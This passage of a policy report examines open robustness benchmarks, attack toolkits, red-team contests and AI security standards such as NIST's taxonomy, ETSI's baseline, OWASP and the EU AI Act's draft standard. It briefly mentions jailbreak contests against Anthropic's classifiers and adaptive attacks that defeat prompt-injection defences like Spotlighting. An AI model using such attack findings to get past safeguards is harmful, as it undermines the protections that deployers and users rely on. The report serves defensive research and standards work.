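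Their success does not show that one prompt would defeat all the defences. To test that, organisers would have to run every successful prompt against every other model and defence. An attack that worked on most of them would be strong evidence of a common fault that a general defence might fix. If successful attacks rarely transferred, developers would have more reason to study each system separately.

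A contest can also help the developer of a closed system. Anthropic let outsiders attack its classifiers without publishing the models, and redesigned the classifiers after later attacks exposed faults. Outsiders cannot check everything, because the company controlled the rules and reported the results.

### Whether openness speeds progress

No controlled experiment appears to have compared open and closed development, for example by giving similar teams the same task and letting only half of them share code and results. Without one, researchers cannot tell how much openness contributed to the rise in robust accuracy since 2017, because networks, training data and computing power improved over the same years.

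The best evidence that open tools, benchmarks and competitions speed progress is that they help researchers find mistakes. The re-tests of 2018, 2020 and 2025 lowered dozens of inflated scores, and would have been much harder without detailed descriptions of the defences. They also saved other developers from building on methods that did not work. Finding mistakes seldom raises the top score on a leaderboard, and may lower it.

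Publishing code and models also saves work. A researcher can load one of RobustBench's networks with a line of code and spend the time saved on a new idea, as Amini and colleagues did. But an error in a shared library can reach thousands of users before someone notices it.

Critics worry that developers will tune their defences to a benchmark. When AutoAttack is the standard test, a developer can keep adjusting a network until it resists AutoAttack's four attacks. RobustBench's maintainers reply that they welcome adaptive attacks for this reason, but that helps only while people keep submitting them. Few researchers will want to spend weeks attacking an old model that nobody uses, and RobustBench's code seems to have last changed around the spring of 2025.

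A popular leaderboard can also focus attention on one kind of attack. In an example from RobustBench's own documentation, an ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all the kinds of damage in that test set, which also includes noise and blur, but the network with the best ℓ∞ score would be a poor choice for a camera system in a foggy port.

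The maintainers answer that research on small input changes has had other benefits, including better transfer to new tasks and robustness to some unseen changes. They also keep separate rankings for common kinds of image damage. Both points are fair, but neither makes the main ranking a good guide to a particular deployment. Bunzel adds that the leaderboard omits ordinary models, so a buyer cannot easily see how much less accurate a robust model is on clean inputs. RobustBench's software does include an ordinary model, and listing several beside the robust ones would be a simple improvement.

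Open tools help attackers too. IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* acknowledges that ART can create attacks, and explains that developers need them to test defences. GARD limited the danger by using attacks that were already public. Most documented attackers have had easier options than running a research library. Even so, a free toolbox reduces the skill needed for attacks like the one on Proofpoint's email filter.

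Sharing the defence itself creates a more serious risk, because an attack that works on one copy of a filter may work against every company that uses it. Draper's answer would be to send them all a better filter, but that works only if someone notices the attack, the maintainers respond and the companies install the update. The main toolbox has three maintainers and many users run old versions, so each of those steps could take longer than the attacker needs.

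Developers can reduce this risk by sharing tests more freely than finished defences. Two companies can run the same attacks, compare their results and still use different filters and permissions. They should also keep some new attacks private until the final test so that nobody can train against them, then publish them for others to check. The delay reduces openness slightly for a few months but makes scores harder to inflate.

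## Public standards, and whether they ask for general or specific defences

A benchmark gives a model a score, such as 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a standard sets out what an organisation has to do or document. Two companies can therefore follow the same standard and have models that would score very differently. Buyers also write standards into contracts and regulators tie legal duties to them, so standards can affect companies that don't follow benchmarks.

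The main public standards bodies describe a general procedure for finding threats and choosing protections, and leave the choice to whoever builds or runs the system. They have avoided settling the dispute over general defences by requiring a particular one, such as adversarial training for every image classifier.

### NIST's taxonomy and control overlays

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US standards institute NIST gives each type of attack a number and lists the known defences with their weaknesses. It names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defences against evasion that have proved resilient. All three are fairly general, but the taxonomy is voluntary and doesn't prescribe them. It makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". It also doesn't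 cover how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system at all, given the attacks it may face.

The advice on prompt injection is slightly more definite. Current defences do not offer full protection, so the taxonomy suggests that designers may assume injections will happen and use several models with different permissions, as CaMeL does.

NIST is turning the taxonomy into more practical guidance through control overlays. A control is a security measure from NIST's general catalogue, such as giving each user only the access they need. An overlay is a set of these controls adapted to one type of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

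In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which matches the taxonomy's numbered attacks to controls. The controls against evasion include threat modelling and quality metrics that a model should meet before deployment. Organisations tailor the controls and apply them "on an as-needed basis". In earlier guidance, NIST said more plainly that organisations could borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply.

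The overlays are therefore more context-specific than the taxonomy, but each still covers very different deployments. The predictive overlay has two examples, a model that predicts when machines will break down and one that screens job applicants. Applicants write the text that the screening model reads, while an outsider would usually have to break into a factory's systems to change its sensor readings. The two deployments would need different defences even if they started from the same list.

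NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay in late 2025, then by June 2026. But in late 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had no document newer than the January outline. The latest news on the page was a name change, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to finish the overlays in 2027.

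### MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

Other public documents collect attacks and defences without setting requirements. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the Proofpoint and Clearview AI cases. OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection first in the 2025 edition. It also publishes a larger guide called the AI Exchange. Outsiders can propose additions to both organisations' material.

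A catalogue such as ATLAS can help a company think of attacks it would otherwise miss, but it is a poor guide to which attacks are common, because several of its cases were researchers' demonstrations.

The catalogues also influence formal standards. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, refers readers to OWASP's AI Exchange under ten of the thirteen principles in its AI security standard, and to ATLAS's list of defences under five. A researcher who adds a new attack to one of these catalogues may therefore reach companies that follow the standard, even if ETSI doesn't revise it.

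### ETSI and ISO/IEC

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers a system from design to disposal. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on British and American government guidelines and on a British code of practice. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do the same.

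The standard requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This sounds like a demand for general robustness, but the standard doesn't specify which attacks, how large a change the attacker can make or how often the system may fail. Another provision lets operators choose controls by weighing several considerations, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company has analysed its threats and tested its system, but has no fixed score for judging whether the system withstands attacks.

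ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, are preparing ISO/IEC 27090, which offers more specific guidance on threats to AI systems. It was still a draft when European standards writers cited it in May 2026. ETSI also refers to ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security. That standard helps a company protect the servers and passwords around a model, but it was not written for adversarial examples.

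### Article 15 and its unfinished standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. High-risk systems include some that screen job applicants and some that are part of regulated products. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume that companies following a listed standard meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

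The standard meant to support the security part of Article 15 is still a draft. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European standards, calls for measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", a phrase taken from the Act. A company has to describe how its system is used, identify weaknesses and threats, and decide which risks matter. It then chooses measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks and to limit the damage. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the company may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

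The draft sets out a procedure for arriving at a context-specific defence, although the procedure applies to every sector. Its testing requirements look stricter than those in ETSI's standard. It has separate clauses on identifying relevant adversarial attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and the criteria for passing a test. Developers often left out these details when they claimed that a defence was robust.

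The draft's definition of an adversarial example is too narrow. It covers only inputs with a "small perturbation", while real attackers often make large changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies people's identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of someone else, often to claim unemployment benefits. The draft probably does cover these attacks, because it also includes "model evasion", which it defines more broadly. But a company that tested only for adversarial examples, as the draft defines them, would miss these attacks.

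CEN and CENELEC had planned to open the draft for comment by August 2025 but did not do so until May 2026. In September, the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité still listed it as under development. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, a standard on quality management took effect as a listed standard on 14 October 2026. A company can therefore benefit from a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for its protection against adversarial attacks.

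### A hospital's X-ray classifier

Suppose that a hospital buys a classifier that marks urgent chest X-rays, and worries that someone could alter a scan to hide an injury. ETSI's standard and NIST's outline would lead it through similar steps with different starting points:

| | ETSI's standard | NIST's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The developer and the hospital analyse the threats | The hospital already has ordinary security controls and adds some for AI |
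| Protection against altered scans | The system must withstand adversarial attacks | The developer models the threats, and metrics can cover resistance to known attacks |
| Test before use | The hospital tests the system with the developer's help | The model should meet the hospital's chosen metrics |
| Minimum robust accuracy | None | None, unless the hospital sets one |
| After a major update | The developer should test it like a new model | The hospital analyses how the change affects the model |

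ETSI puts more emphasis on communication. If the developer cannot fix a weakness, it has to tell the hospital, which must tell the people who use the classifier. A radiologist who knows that an altered scan could fool the classifier may check surprising results more carefully. NIST's outline has more guidance for the hospital on access, such as giving each automated service its own identity and letting it reach only the data it needs. Limiting access may be more useful than disclosure, because it could also make patients' records harder to alter.

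One hospital could follow the procedure in either document and require 90% accuracy under an adaptive white-box attack, while another could follow the same procedure, run a few old attacks and accept 60%. NIST's reference to "known attack types" makes it easy to settle for a static test.

A fixed minimum score for every deployment would not necessarily be better. A perturbation budget chosen for holiday photographs might be large enough to hide a faint shadow on an X-ray, so that even a doctor could not read the altered image correctly. A standard could instead require the hospital to publish its threat model, the attacks it tried and the results, so that others could see if its testing was weak.

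### Who comments, and what changes

Anyone can send NIST comments by email or join its discussion channel. Vassilev and colleagues thank the people who commented on their draft and call the comments essential to improving it, but do not explain what changed as a result. For the overlay project, NIST invited comments on an earlier paper and then reduced the examples for predictive AI from four to two in its January outline, without explaining there whether commenters had asked for this. Publishing each comment with a reply would let outsiders see whether taking part makes a difference.

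European standards take more effort to influence. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment on a draft, even without belonging to the national standards body. By 2025, 31 of the 34 national bodies had an online platform for comments, according to CEN (2025). Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status on the AI committee, including groups for workers, consumers and equality. These organisations can comment on drafts, but only countries can vote.

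Cost and publicity may also narrow the range of people who comment. In Germany, DIN sells the draft from €149.80 (*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026), a small sum for a company but enough to discourage a student or a volunteer. Danish Standards aimed its seminar on the draft mainly at AI companies, security professionals, compliance staff and public authorities. Its list did not include patients and job applicants, whom the high-risk rules are partly meant to protect. It also left out academic researchers who break defences, who would be the best people to judge whether the required tests are strong enough. A complaint to the European Ombudsman also concerns the transparency of this work and the range of experts on the committee.

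### Standards in a fast-moving field

The taxonomy shows how quickly security advice can become outdated. In March 2025, it listed Spotlighting among the methods proposed against prompt injection. Seven months later, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks could defeat Spotlighting on nearly every task with one model. The taxonomy was not wrong, because it included a warning that no current method was fully protective, but a company that simply picked a defence from its list could have chosen badly. The 2025 edition was still the final one in November 2026, and Vassilev and colleagues had not yet published a revision to correct an error noted in June 2025. ETSI's standard, adopted in December 2025, still refers to the previous edition.

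In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described a temporary shortcut that speeds up AI Act standards by removing some opportunities to change them. If countries support a draft in the public enquiry, the bodies skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. A draft could therefore be published with a serious gap that a researcher had already found. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus.

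ETSI also moved quickly to adopt its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). The public enquiry in Slovenia closed only eight days before adoption, which left little time for substantial changes. However, ETSI had published an earlier version as a technical specification in April 2025, so some people already knew the contents.

A testing procedure goes out of date more slowly than a list of defences. The advice to test a system against attackers who know how it works will still be good when today's filters are obsolete. This is a strong practical reason for standards to leave the choice of defence open, provided they are strict about how organisations test the defences they choose.

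### What conformity proves

A certificate that a company follows a standard may mislead buyers even more easily than a mathematical certificate, because it does not rule out any specified attack. ETSI promotes its standard as a source of "robust assurance", but according to the standard itself, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after organisations apply the controls. The European draft also offers no guarantee against all attacks.

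Voluntary documents can also gain legal weight. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note on a related NIST draft, predicts that the draft could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and for people suing a company after an attack. This would give companies a good reason to follow the procedure, but it could also encourage them to spend more on documenting their diligence than on trying to break their own systems.

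Neither ETSI's standard nor NIST's outline presents evidence that organisations following it suffer fewer successful attacks. It is early to expect any, because ETSI's standard is new and the overlays and the European cybersecurity standard are unfinished. Researchers could start by having the same red team attack similar systems from companies that do and do not follow ETSI's standard. Counting reported incidents would be less reliable, because a company that begins monitoring its models to meet the standard may notice and report more of the attacks it receives.
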